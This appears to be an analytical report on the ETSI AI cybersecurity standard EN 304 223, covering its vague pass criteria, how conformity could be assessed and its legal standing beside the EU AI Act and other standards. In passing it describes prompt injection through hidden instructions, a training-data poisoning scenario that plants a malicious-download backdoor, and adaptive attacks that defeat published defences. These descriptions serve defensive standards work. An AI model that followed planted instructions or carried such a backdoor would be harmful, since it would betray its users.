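Provision 5.1.2-2 has no pass criterion. It requires developers and operators to build AI systems that can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. An assessor might send an e-mail assistant 1,000 messages with hidden instructions and find that it follows the instructions in 20 of them. One assessor might pass the assistant because it resisted 98% of the attacks, while another might fail it because a real attacker can keep trying. If each message had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

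ETSI does not say which attacks a system must withstand, how much effort to expect from the attacker or how many failures to tolerate. "Withstand" cannot mean resisting every attack, because ETSI acknowledges in another provision that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls their operators apply.

Provision 5.1.3-1.3 lets the operator set the criterion. System Operators "shall" apply controls to the risks they have identified, taking account of cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". An assessor can check whether an operator has decided how much risk to accept and has kept to that decision, but has no basis for calling the decision wrong. Two hospitals could run the same scan-reading model, one with strong protection and the other with very little, and both could pass.

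The table gives more examples, roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Provision | Requirement | What an assessor can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Release hashes of model components | Whether the hash matches the file | Which algorithms are acceptable |
| 5.2.2-4 | Publish a policy on reporting vulnerabilities | Whether the policy is public | Whether it is "clear and accessible" |
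| 5.2.2-3 | Keep non-public training data inside training and development environments | Where copies of the data are | Little, but the assessor needs inside access |
| 5.2.3-4 | Tell End-users before updating a model | The dates of the notice and the update | How much notice is enough |
| 5.2.1-4.2 | Protect training data or model weights that could be confidential | Which protections exist | Whether they are "proportionate" |
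| 5.1.3-1.3 | Apply controls to identified risks | Whether the operator followed its own risk tolerance | Whether that tolerance is sensible |
| 5.1.2-2 | Withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | How the system responds to chosen tests | Which tests to use and what result is a pass |

ETSI's guide fills some of these gaps. It suggests at least a month's notice of model updates and says "regularly" can mean continuously for high risks or as little as once a year for low ones. But the guide is informative, not binding, so a supplier that gives its users one day's notice still meets the requirement.

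### Counting the requirements

In the count of 49 requirements and 23 recommendations, each numbered provision is one item, including sub-provisions such as 5.2.4-2.1. A provision counts as a requirement if it contains the word "shall".

Four of the 49 (5.1.2-7, 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-2 and 5.2.4-1) contain both verbs, so part of each is optional. For example, 5.1.3-1 requires developers and operators to analyse threats to their systems, but only recommends that the analysis cover data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference.

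An assessor would have more than 49 things to check, because the word "shall" appears 59 times in those provisions and a single "shall" can cover several duties. Provision 5.2.2-5, for example, requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain both an incident management plan and a recovery plan, which makes six duties. But some requirements apply only in certain circumstances. A developer can ignore the provision on protecting an API (an interface through which other software can use the model) if it doesn't offer one to outsiders.

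Recommendations are most common in the provisions on testing (four of six) and monitoring (three of four), where an assessor would particularly want firm evidence. Operators "shall" log system and user actions but only "should" analyse the logs, so an operator that never analyses them can still conform.

The duty to test models before release is also weaker than it sounds, because the provision does not require a good result. If a developer finds serious weaknesses, other provisions apply, including one that requires it to tell operators about any threat it cannot resolve. Sharing the test findings is recommended but not required.

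### The supporting documents

ETSI's implementation guide, TR 104 128, describes the threat, suggests measures and lists further reading for each provision. Most of the measures come in separate versions for a chatbot, a fraud-detection system, a commercial language-model platform and an open-access language model.

John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at Kainos, wrote the original British guide, according to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. He co-leads OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, and the guide's chatbot examples refer to that list repeatedly. This may be why the guide is better on prompt injection than the standard. The guide defines the term and recommends testing a chatbot with instructions hidden in uploaded PDF files. An assessor who followed it would test for prompt injection even though no provision names the attack.

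The guide is still mainly for suppliers. ETSI suggests using it to develop test scenarios, but verifying conformity is outside the guide's scope, and ETSI lets suppliers meet the provisions in other ways.

A separate document, TS 104 216, *Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)*, is meant to cover verification. The introduction to the European Standard refers to it as if it already existed, but in January 2026 a techUK article on Wired-Gov described it as "currently in development". It has probably not been published since. In June 2026 it was not among the four documents shown on *TC SAI*, the ETSI committee's web page, though these were only a selection.

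It is therefore uncertain how TS 104 216 will turn a provision into a test. ETSI's 2021 equivalent for consumer devices, TS 103 701, suggests a likely method. The supplier states which provisions its product meets and how. A laboratory checks first whether the described measures would satisfy each provision, then whether the product works as described.

This would work well for hashes. For the requirement to withstand attacks, the supplier would describe its defences and the laboratory would test them. But unless TS 104 216 also prescribes the attacks, a supplier could pass by describing modest defences against attacks it expects to stop.

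ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066), the committee's report on testing, appeared in 2024, nearly five years after ISG SAI agreed at its first meeting, in October 2019, to write a report on the subject. The implementation guide refers readers to it for testing before release and before deployment. Because it is a Technical Report, an assessor can use its methods but cannot fail a supplier for ignoring them.

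ETSI's *Proofs of Concepts Framework* (TR 104 067, 2024) is the committee's version of GR SAI 013, the ISG's 2023 framework for projects that try out security techniques. A proof of concept can show that a defence works in one setting, which may help a committee decide what it can reasonably require, but it does not show whether a product meets the requirements.

### An example: where did the training data come from?

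Suppose a company trains a language model on a billion public web pages. An attacker has edited some of those pages so that the model will recommend a malicious download whenever a user mentions a certain program. Months after training, a security researcher reports which pages the attacker changed and when. The company needs to know whether its training data included the edited versions.

Provision 5.2.4-2 prepares for reports of poisoned pages by requiring developers to document the origin, collection and use of public training data. The address of each page and the time of collection appear only in provision 5.2.4-2.1, as details that the record "should include at a minimum". The word "should" makes them optional. If the binding part is read literally, a developer could meet it with a note that it had collected text from public websites with its own software and used it for initial training.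 Such a note would be useless for checking whether a page reported as poisoned was in the training data.

The guidance is more demanding than the provision. ETSI advises platform developers to record which scraping tools they used, when they ran them and any poisoning risks they found. A project that accepts data from volunteers should require them to supply the address and time of collection with every contribution. The guide also extends this record-keeping to documents that a chatbot looks up while answering questions, although the provision covers only training data.

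For this provision, the guide also cites TR 104 048, the committee's report on the data supply chain, which has the same title as ISG SAI's 2021 report. This citation is a more direct link to the group's early work than anything in the standard.

An assessor who wanted more than a written policy would probably ask for:

1. A list of all public sources, with the developer's procedure for adding new ones.
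2. A random sample from the training data, with the matching record for each item.
3. Evidence that the developer made the records at the time of collection, for instance in storage that nobody can alter later.
4. A demonstration in which the assessor names a page and a date, and the developer works out whether the model trained on it.

If 1% of the pages had no record, the chance that 300 randomly chosen pages would all have one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An assessor who finds 300 complete records in such a sample can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the pages lack one.

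But 1% of a billion pages is ten million, and an attacker needs far fewer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with about 250 malicious documents. That was enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones had trained on much more clean data.

Even perfect records would not show that the data was clean, because a poisoned page has an address and a date like any other. The developer might also be unable to tell what the page contained on the day of collection unless it had kept a copy or a hash of the text, and the standard does not specifically require either. If the developer had adapted somebody else's model, its own records would not cover the data used to train the original.

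With the records, a developer can investigate whether a reported attack affected its model instead of having to guess, but finding the poisoned pages doesn't repair the model.

*18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes TR 104 180, a separate report from ETSI's data committee that gives 18 metrics for data quality and the formulas to calculate them. The metrics include measures of completeness, duplicates, privacy and whether the documentation allows users to trace data to its source.

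That report tested the metrics on two public datasets. Sensor readings from aircraft engines scored well. A US census dataset triggered a bias warning because it labelled about 31% of men but only 11% of women as high earners. It also failed on privacy because age, race, sex and country together singled out some individuals.

An assessor could use metrics like these to replace a vague judgement about documentation with a number. They would be less useful against a careful attacker, whose pages could be complete, unique, up to date and easy to trace.

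### Does a pass show security or good paperwork?

The example supports a common objection to standards like EN 304 223, that they certify paperwork. Most of the 49 requirements are for organisations to assess, document, plan, train or inform, and relatively few describe a property of the AI system itself. A large company with a compliance department could produce all the documents for a system that any competent attacker can break, and a small company with a safer system could fail because nobody wrote down its threat analysis.

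Doubts about conformance testing predate AI security. According to a 2024 ITU presentation on TC SAI's survey of the AI security field, the "limits of cybersecurity conformance testing" were already evident in 1967.

ETSI's descriptions of the standard have not always reflected these limits. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* quotes Scott Cadzow, TC SAI's chair, as saying that the work behind the standard lets organisations have "full confidence" in AI systems built to be secure. Passing an assessment against the current text could not justify that much confidence.

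The usual reply is that the drafters had no accepted measure of robustness to require instead. Measures do exist for narrow problems. For an image classifier *f*, researchers can choose a limit ε and call the classifier robust on an image *x* if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ no larger than ε

They can then report the share of test images for which this holds. But a sticker on a stop sign may be a larger change than ε allows, and a malicious sentence in an e-mail has no obvious size. ETSI's TR 103 910, a report on testing machine-learning systems, offers metrics for robustness and security, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. A metric does not determine what score is good enough for a hospital or a spam filter.

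Test scores can also be badly misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. If the standard had set a maximum attack success rate, suppliers could have met it with the designers' original figures.

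This is a good argument against putting one universal score in a baseline standard, but it does not justify everything the drafters left optional. ETSI could require developers to tell operators which attacks they tried, how much effort they put in and how often they succeeded. Buyers could then compare products and judge the results for their own purposes without an agreed pass mark. Developers worried that this information would help attackers could share it in confidence.

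Provision 5.1.2-6, which requires limiting an AI system's permissions, improves security without anyone having to measure the model's robustness. An assessor can list the permissions, ask what each one is for, and try to make the system do something it isn't permitted to do. For example, the assessor could try to make an e-mail assistant send a message when it is only permitted to read messages.

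ETSI's guidance on this provision advises developers to consider every state a model could get into, including unintended ones, and to ask a security specialist what harm they could do with the same permissions. Deciding which permissions a system needs can still be difficult, but an assessor can test whether the limits work, much as they would for ordinary software.

### Assessment in practice

Companies already sell assessments of AI systems. In October 2026, BSI, the British national standards body, launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and the management of product risks. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) links them to growing demand for independent testing. The schemes partly overlap with EN 304 223 in subject, but a certificate from one of them would not show that a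 system meets the standard's 49 requirements.

The British government has acknowledged that the assurance market needs help. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) has a chapter on the challenges that outside assessors face and another on possible interventions to raise quality. Without TS 104 216, assessors also have to devise their own methods for checking systems against EN 304 223, so two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same system. Published trials in which several assessors independently examined one system would show how often this happens.

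A verdict may also go out of date quickly because developers keep changing their models. In the workshop slides *AI Security Standards*, Cadzow (2025) warned that verifying integrity would not be straightforward "as the data is always changing". EN 304 223 recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

ETSI (2026) has published a separate specification, TS 104 008, for automated, continuous conformity assessment because it considers audits at a single point in time no longer sufficient. The specification covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security. Automation would suit the most testable provisions of EN 304 223. A program could compare hashes after every release or raise an alarm when an assistant gains a new permission, but it could not decide whether a hospital's tolerance for risk was reasonable.

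## Does the finished standard bind anyone?

National standards bodies have to adopt EN 304 223, but the companies that build or run AI systems don't have to follow it. A company can ignore all 72 provisions and still sell its product lawfully, unless it has agreed with a customer to follow them or a law gives them legal effect. EU law usually does this through harmonised standards.

### How a standard gains legal effect

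Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, explains. The AI Act, for example, requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity for some systems but does not specify how to look for poisoned data. A harmonised standard can fill in such details, and it gains legal effect in five steps:

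1. **Request.** The Commission formally asks one or more of the three recognised standards bodies to write standards in support of a particular law.
2. **Drafting.** A committee writes the text, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
3. **Assessment.** The Commission checks whether the text covers the legal requirements it is supposed to cover.
4. **Citation.** If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
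5. **Presumption of conformity.** From then on, authorities must presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The first step alone can take months. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request to European Standards Organisations* (2024) is a draft request for the Cyber Resilience Act, the law on products with digital components. The Commission invited feedback on the draft until 16 May 2024 and issued the request nine months later.

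Until it is cited, a requested standard has no more legal effect than any other European Standard. *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, a newsletter article by adamleonsmith, points out that standards bodies could in theory adopt a blank or gibberish text. It adds that citation typically comes months or even years after publication.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If a company that sells software for sorting job applications follows a cited standard on AI cybersecurity, a regulator who considers the software insecure has to show why. If it doesn't follow one, the company has to show that its own measures satisfy the law. Harmonised standards are still voluntary, because a company may do this even when a cited standard exists. But it needs a good reason to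 give up the presumption, and for some biometric systems it would also have to pay for an outside assessment that it could otherwise avoid.

### The legal status of EN 304 223

EN 304 223 never went through the first step. Its foreword names ETSI's committee as the author and mentions no request from the Commission, and it has no annex linking its provisions to a law. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists "None" under related directives or regulations.

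The Commission does not appear to have requested or cited the standard since. ETSI's *A world first* (2026), a magazine article from May, describes the standard as "positioned to support" the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions. ETSI would surely have mentioned any citation. The Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards only to CEN and CENELEC. In *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, Cadzow (2025) acknowledged that ETSI had not been invited to take part, but maintained that its work was "still valid to the AI Act".

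He has a point, because a company can use any standard as evidence that it complies, even one the Commission has not cited. According to adamleonsmith, the company then has to explain in its quality management documents how the standard's requirements relate to those of the law. That is fairly easy for the provision on limiting a system's permissions, since a regulator can see what the limits prevent. It is much harder for the provision on withstanding adversarial attacks, where the company would have to choose and defend both the tests and the pass mark.

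ETSI's article also claims that the status of European Standard brings "alignment with European legislation". This is only loosely true. The standard covers many of the same subjects as the AI Act, but following it creates no presumption of conformity.

### The AI Act's own cybersecurity standard

The AI Act sets its strictest technical requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives examples such as software for sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan or assisting in robotic surgery. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle.

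Article 15(5) deals with cybersecurity. A high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit its weaknesses and alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, its provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a ready-made component used in training
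- model evasion
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model itself

ISG SAI's problem statement covered evasion, but EN 304 223 does not name it. In this respect, the law is closer to ETSI's early reports than the standard is, though this doesn't show that the reports influenced the law.

The standard for Article 15(5) of the AI Act will be EN 18282, if it passes. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, sent out a draft in May 2026, which is called prEN 18282 until national bodies approve it. Under that draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a provider first describes the system and its surroundings, then identifies its vulnerabilities, threats and relevant risks. The provider then selects measures, tests them and documents the results. An annex sets out how the text relates to the Act.

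| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | ETSI's TC SAI | CEN and CENELEC's JTC 21 |
| Written at the Commission's request | No | Yes |
| Systems covered | AI systems that somebody will deploy | High-risk systems, though others can use it |
| Ordinary cybersecurity | Partly covered | Left to other standards |
| Prompt injection | Named in the introduction | Direct and indirect forms defined |
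| Testing | Six provisions, mostly recommendations | A full clause, including red teaming and acceptance criteria |
| Stage in late 2026 | Published and adopted nationally | Enquiry closed, not known to be published |

The draft is narrower than EN 304 223 but apparently much more detailed. For each of the five problems in the law, it has separate clauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control, and it adds a clause on threats to generative models. The clause on adversarial testing covers how much the tester should assume an attacker knows about the system. This assumption can greatly change the system's score, because an attacker with a copy of the model can search it for weak points, while one who sees only its answers has to guess.

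According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. EN 304 223 has no such criteria for its requirement to withstand attacks. The draft's criteria may still leave much to judgement. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use a different measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Like ETSI, CEN-CENELEC acknowledges that no provider can eliminate every risk.

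Leaving out ordinary cybersecurity makes sense for a standard devoted to Article 15(5), but it leaves the same gap as ISG SAI's reports, because attackers can combine ordinary and AI-specific methods. CEN-CENELEC says that the usual security requirements for infrastructure still apply and refers readers to other standards. EN 304 223 includes some of these requirements, such as plans for handling incidents and a policy on reporting vulnerabilities, so a provider could sensibly use both documents.

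The two documents are not fully consistent. CEN-CENELEC uses the AI Act's definition of an AI system, while ETSI uses one from the international vocabulary. They also name roles differently. The AI Act's "provider" will often be the "Developer" in ETSI's standard, and its "deployer" will often be the "System Operator", but a company cannot assume that they always match.

The national enquiry on the draft ran from 7 May to 6 July 2026, according to ISS's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards body's catalogue. The committee then has to address the comments, and a final vote normally follows. The final vote on JTC 21's quality management standard closed in June 2026, with publication planned for 4 August, according to iTeh Standards' *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). If the cybersecurity standard also needs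 about two months between the vote and publication, it is unlikely to appear before 2027. The Commission would then have to assess and cite it.

### How late standards moved the law

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products such as medical devices. Companies would have had to comply without a cited cybersecurity standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates and entered into force six days before the first deadline.

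| High-risk systems | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the AI Act | Software that sorts CVs | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under other EU safety laws | AI in a surgical robot | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the preamble, the legislators attributed the delay to the late preparation of standards, the lack of alternative guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the rules. They concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, a notice from Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, also explains that companies needed access to the standards before the rules took effect.

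The Commission had wanted to tie the dates even more closely to the standards. Under its proposal, the obligations would have started six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, with the longer period for AI in products. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an article by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Fixed dates make planning easier for companies and prevent a slow committee from postponing the law indefinitely, but the original problem remains if the cybersecurity standard is late again.

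JTC 21 and the Commission now have about a year to finish, assess and cite that standard before the first new date. This is possible but tight, given how long citation can take. A company also needs the text well before the deadline, because it may have to redesign its product or collect test evidence. As a fallback, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

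The delay also affects sales after the requirements take effect. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A company that launches its CV-sorting software in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 15 for that version. Since developers update AI systems often, how long a system stays exempt will depend largely on which changes regulators consider significant.

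In October 2026, the Commission proposed broader changes to European standardisation to cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that companies could use "interim outputs" to support their claims of conformity, and that the EU would use outside specifications more under certain conditions. If Parliament and the Council agree, companies might be able to make some legal use of an unfinished standard such as prEN 18282 before it is cited. It is less clear whether EN 304 223 would benefit.

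### ETSI's comparison with the AI Act

ETSI (2025) published its own comparison, *AI Act mapping and gap analysis to ETSI workplan* (TR 104 065), a month after the technical specification. TC SAI went through the Act article by article and noted which ETSI documents might help with each. It found 888 instances of "shall", few of them directed at technical standards.

ETSI states in the report that a standards body "cannot simply choose to publish" a harmonised standard, and that ETSI was not preparing any for the AI Act. Apart from the comparison, TC SAI had not started any document specifically for the Act. Experts from TC SAI and JTC 21 can attend each other's meetings, and ETSI hoped that JTC 21 would cite its specifications. JTC 21's draft has no normative references, so no ETSI document is part of its requirements.

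One table links each of the 13 principles in TS 104 223 to articles of the AI Act. It links seven to Article 15, including those on secure design, infrastructure, the supply chain and testing. ETSI describes the principle on secure design as much more detailed than the law, which is fair, but that detail does not prove compliance.

In its entry for Article 15, ETSI only notes growing interest in metrics for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and points to an "initial requirement" in its specification on explicability. Elsewhere in the report, ETSI suggests that its documents may meet Article 15, including the reports on mitigation strategies and hardware that ISG SAI originally wrote, although neither contains any requirements. ETSI also warns that conforming to a document in its mapping does not give complete assurance of meeting the intent of the corresponding article.

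The report is more useful where it identifies unfinished work. ETSI had started work on a common format for reporting AI incidents, which could help with the duty to report serious ones. It also warned that the human oversight required by Article 14 might keep some AI agents off the market. It was studying whether methods from functional safety could allow reasonable oversight without a person approving every step.

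Part of the comparison is already out of date. ETSI linked its first principle, on staff awareness of security threats, to the AI Act's duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Parliament and the Council weakened that duty in 2026, so companies must now take measures to support AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

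ETSI writes standards at the European Commission's request for the Cyber Resilience Act, which takes full effect in December 2027. The Commission sent that request to all three European standards bodies in February 2025, and more than 30 standards are in preparation.

In August 2026, ETSI sent 17 final drafts to 41 organisations for approval, as Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*. Each covers a product category, such as browsers, firewalls, password managers, smart home appliances or internet-connected toys. The comment periods ended between mid-September and mid-November, depending on the product, and ETSI expected to have the final versions by December.

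Manufacturers can demonstrate compliance without following these standards, so Poireault's description of them as standards that vendors "will have to meet" is too strong. But for some important categories of product, a manufacturer can assess its own product only if it has followed a cited standard or an accepted alternative. Otherwise it has to pay an outside body to do the assessment.

CEN and CENELEC published the first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act on 18 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it sets out general cybersecurity principles for a product's whole life, and the standards for individual products will build on it. The Commission announced the standard's publication but not its citation in the Official Journal, so it may not give a presumption of conformity yet.

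ETSI replaced ISG SAI with TC SAI partly to work on requests like this one. But the drafts for the Cyber Resilience Act are in the online folder of ETSI's general cybersecurity committee, and none of the 17 product categories is for AI systems, so TC SAI does not seem to have written a requested standard so far. The main benefit of its change of status has been that it can produce a European Standard on its own initiative.

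Some products fall under both laws. CV-sorting software that an employer installs on its own computers is a product with digital elements and also a high-risk AI system. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to spare the company from proving the same thing twice. The law treats the software as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if two conditions hold:

- The software and the company's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.
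- The company's declaration of conformity shows that the software achieves the level of protection required by Article 15.

The second condition means that a general product standard will probably not be enough alone. Secure updates and strong passwords do little against a poisoned training set, so the company would still need evidence about attacks specific to AI, which prEN 18282 is meant to address. The company must meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements separately. It normally follows the AI Act's conformity assessment procedure, except for some products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical.

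### Britain, buyers and contracts

British law does not require anyone to follow EN 304 223 or the Code of Practice behind it, though the government has kept regulation under consideration.

The UK government could go further, as it has with consumer devices. Under the 2023 regulations of the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, manufacturers can meet the legal requirements on passwords, vulnerability reports and security updates by complying with certain provisions of EN 303 645, ETSI's standard for such devices. The government chose a few provisions that authorities could check and left the rest voluntary. A similar law for AI could select, for example, the duties to publish file hashes and a policy on reporting vulnerabilities.

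Public buyers can give force to a standard without a new law. Under the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, an authority that uses standards to specify what it wants must refer first to national standards that adopt European ones, and must add the words "or equivalent". The December 2025 vote therefore made the AI security requirements more useful for public tenders than they had been as a technical specification.

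So far, most documented uses of EN 304 223 are by standards bodies. National bodies have adopted it, and ETSI has compared its requirements with an AI cybersecurity profile from NIST and with Singapore's AI security guidelines, to make the standard easier to use abroad. In its May 2026 article, ETSI promised businesses lower compliance costs but did not name a buyer, insurer or regulator that requires the standard.

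A contract can bind a supplier more tightly than the standard does. A hospital could require some of what the standard only recommends, such as independent testing and detailed records of public training data. An insurer could set similar conditions before covering losses from an attack. In both cases, the contract would need to include the pass criteria that the standard lacks.

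## How do other bodies do the early work on AI security?

While ETSI was working towards EN 304 223, many other organisations were writing about the same attacks. *ETSI AI Security Technical Committee (SAI) Work Items 001 and 002*, Rutkowski's early 2024 survey of the field for ETSI's TC SAI, lists more than 40 forums that develop AI techniques, standards or working practices, and more than 22 with a major effect on AI security.

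These bodies differ in who may take part, what they produce, who approves it, how it leads to a formal standard and how long that takes. ETSI's early group, for example, let outsiders contribute but not vote, and it approved its own reports.

### ISO and IEC: a formal standard made of guidance

ISO/IEC 27090 is the closest international counterpart to ISG SAI's reports. ISO and IEC published it on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026). It covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. For each threat, it spends about a page explaining how the attack works, what damage it can do and how to detect and limit it, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary on the standard. An annex maps the attacks to the stages of an AI system's life, much as ISG SAI's grid did.

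At ISO and IEC, national standards bodies appoint the experts and cast the votes. Outside organisations with liaison status can contribute but not vote. A committee that is unsure about a subject can open a preliminary work item so that experts can explore it before anyone commits to a document. In March 2026, the security evaluation working group ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026) had a preliminary work item open on the vocabulary of two existing standards for evaluating IT products. It was also ready to move another project, on evaluating AI functions under those standards, to a first working draft.

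ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years:

- **2022:** A working group of SC 27, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information security, starts work.
- **21 March 2024:** Voting closes on the committee draft, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 27090*.
- **April 2025:** The draft standard goes out for public enquiry, which in Germany ran until 9 July, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025).
- **12 March 2026:** The text reaches the final-draft stage, as ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* records.
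- **14 October 2026:** ISO and IEC publish the standard.

ISG SAI published its own catalogue of defences 17 months after its first meeting. The ISO and IEC procedure took longer but secured the agreement of national bodies around the world, and because the work started later, the experts could include prompt injection.

ISO/IEC 27090 is a formal standard, but it offers guidance rather than requirements. A supplier can follow its advice but has little basis for claiming conformity. By contrast, ETSI's April 2025 specification had 49 provisions with requirements, but only one committee had approved it.

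ISO/IEC 27090 also has a narrower scope than ETSI's work. It covers attacks on AI systems but not the use of AI for attack or defence. The 2024 committee draft covered security "threats and failures", but the published version covers "threats and compromises". ISO27001security criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents, such as design flaws and bugs, and threats from an organisation's own staff.

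ISO and IEC also publish technical reports, which can help prepare for a standard. Their AI committee, SC 42, published a report in 2021 giving an overview of the robustness of neural networks. Two years later it published a full standard on assessing that robustness with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving how a system behaves. Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists both. ISG SAI's founders had the same sequence in mind, a survey first and then a standard on the part that is ready.

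### ITU-T: requirements that governments must approve

ITU-T's members include governments, companies and universities. For early work it can set up a focus group, which also admits non-members. A focus group can write reports, but it cannot approve Recommendations (ITU-T's standards) and has to pass its results to a permanent study group. It therefore has less power than an ETSI ISG, which can approve its own specifications.

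ITU-T's Study Group 17, which deals with security, created a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents in June 2026. The *Executive Summary* (2026) of that month's meeting names a chair from Thales and a vice-chair from Huawei. The focus group's first meeting was due to start in Paris on 30 November, according to the *Circulars*.

The study group's main text on AI security, ITU-T's *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2023), or X.2211, began as an ordinary work item in September 2023 rather than in a focus group. The South Korean government and three Korean organisations supported it: the internet security agency KISA, the research institute ETRI and Soonchunhyang University. The editors set out to add detailed requirements to the high-level measures in ISO/IEC 27090. They also took their model of an AI system from ISO/IEC 27091, a companion document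 on privacy.

On 10 June 2026, nearly 33 months after the work began, the study group "determined" X.2211. This means that it considered the draft mature enough to put to governments, not that it approved the draft. Approval takes two more steps:

1. ITU-T asks its member states whether the study group may consider the text for approval at its next meeting. At least 70% of those that reply must agree.
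2. The study group discusses the text at that meeting and can approve it only if no national delegation objects.

ITU-T consulted on X.2211 and 18 other drafts in June 2026. On 15 October, its record still listed X.2211 as "determined", not yet approved. The next plenary meeting that could approve it runs from 20 to 29 January 2027, so approval in 2026 is unlikely.

Most drafts that reach this stage are approved. At the June meeting, the study group approved ten that had been through consultation but not an eleventh, on digital watermarking. The requirement that there be no objections gives a single government more power than it would have at ETSI, where a country that opposes a draft at the second vote needs allies to defeat it.

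Outsiders will find it hard to judge X.2211 before then, because ITU-T (2026) restricts the text to people with an ITU account.

ITU-T can take up a new subject quickly, but a finished Recommendation on it could still take years. In June 2026, the study group accepted 71 of 78 proposals for new work items. Eighteen came from its experts on AI security, including a report on weaknesses in OpenClaw, a framework for AI agents.

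### CEN and CENELEC: from a roadmap to a committee

CEN and CENELEC started with a plan for standards instead of a study of attacks. They set up a focus group on AI in December 2018, according to the European Commission, and it finished its roadmap in September 2020. Six months later they announced JTC 21, the joint committee now writing standards for the AI Act.

It is hard to say how much the roadmap contributed. CEN-CENELEC (2021) based the new committee on recommendations from two other documents: its own response to a Commission white paper and a German roadmap for AI standards. The focus group may well have helped with the response.

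Bezombes, the focus group's co-chair, expected the new committee to rely heavily on international work. In his slides *AI and Cybersecurity* (2021), he wrote that most SC 42 standards would form the basis of European ones. He listed safety, ethics and sovereignty as subjects on which Europe might act by itself, and added security with a question mark.

JTC 21 eventually wrote its own cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. ISO/IEC 27090 could not have served the same purpose, because following guidance written for any organisation does not show that a product meets Article 15 of the AI Act. The European draft went out for national enquiry in May 2026, more than seven years after the focus group began.

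### NIST: a government agency that writes first drafts

NIST can publish documents without a vote by members or national bodies. It invites comments from anyone and then decides on the text itself. It published its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, this way and released a new edition in 2025. Formal standards, including EN 304 223, cite the catalogue, but a supplier cannot conform to it because it sets no requirements.

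NIST is also drafting control overlays for AI. An overlay is a set of security controls chosen from NIST's general catalogue, which US government agencies already use, and adapted to one kind of system. For example, an overlay for e-mail assistants could set stricter rules on what they may send. An organisation that already uses the catalogue would only have to learn what is different about AI.

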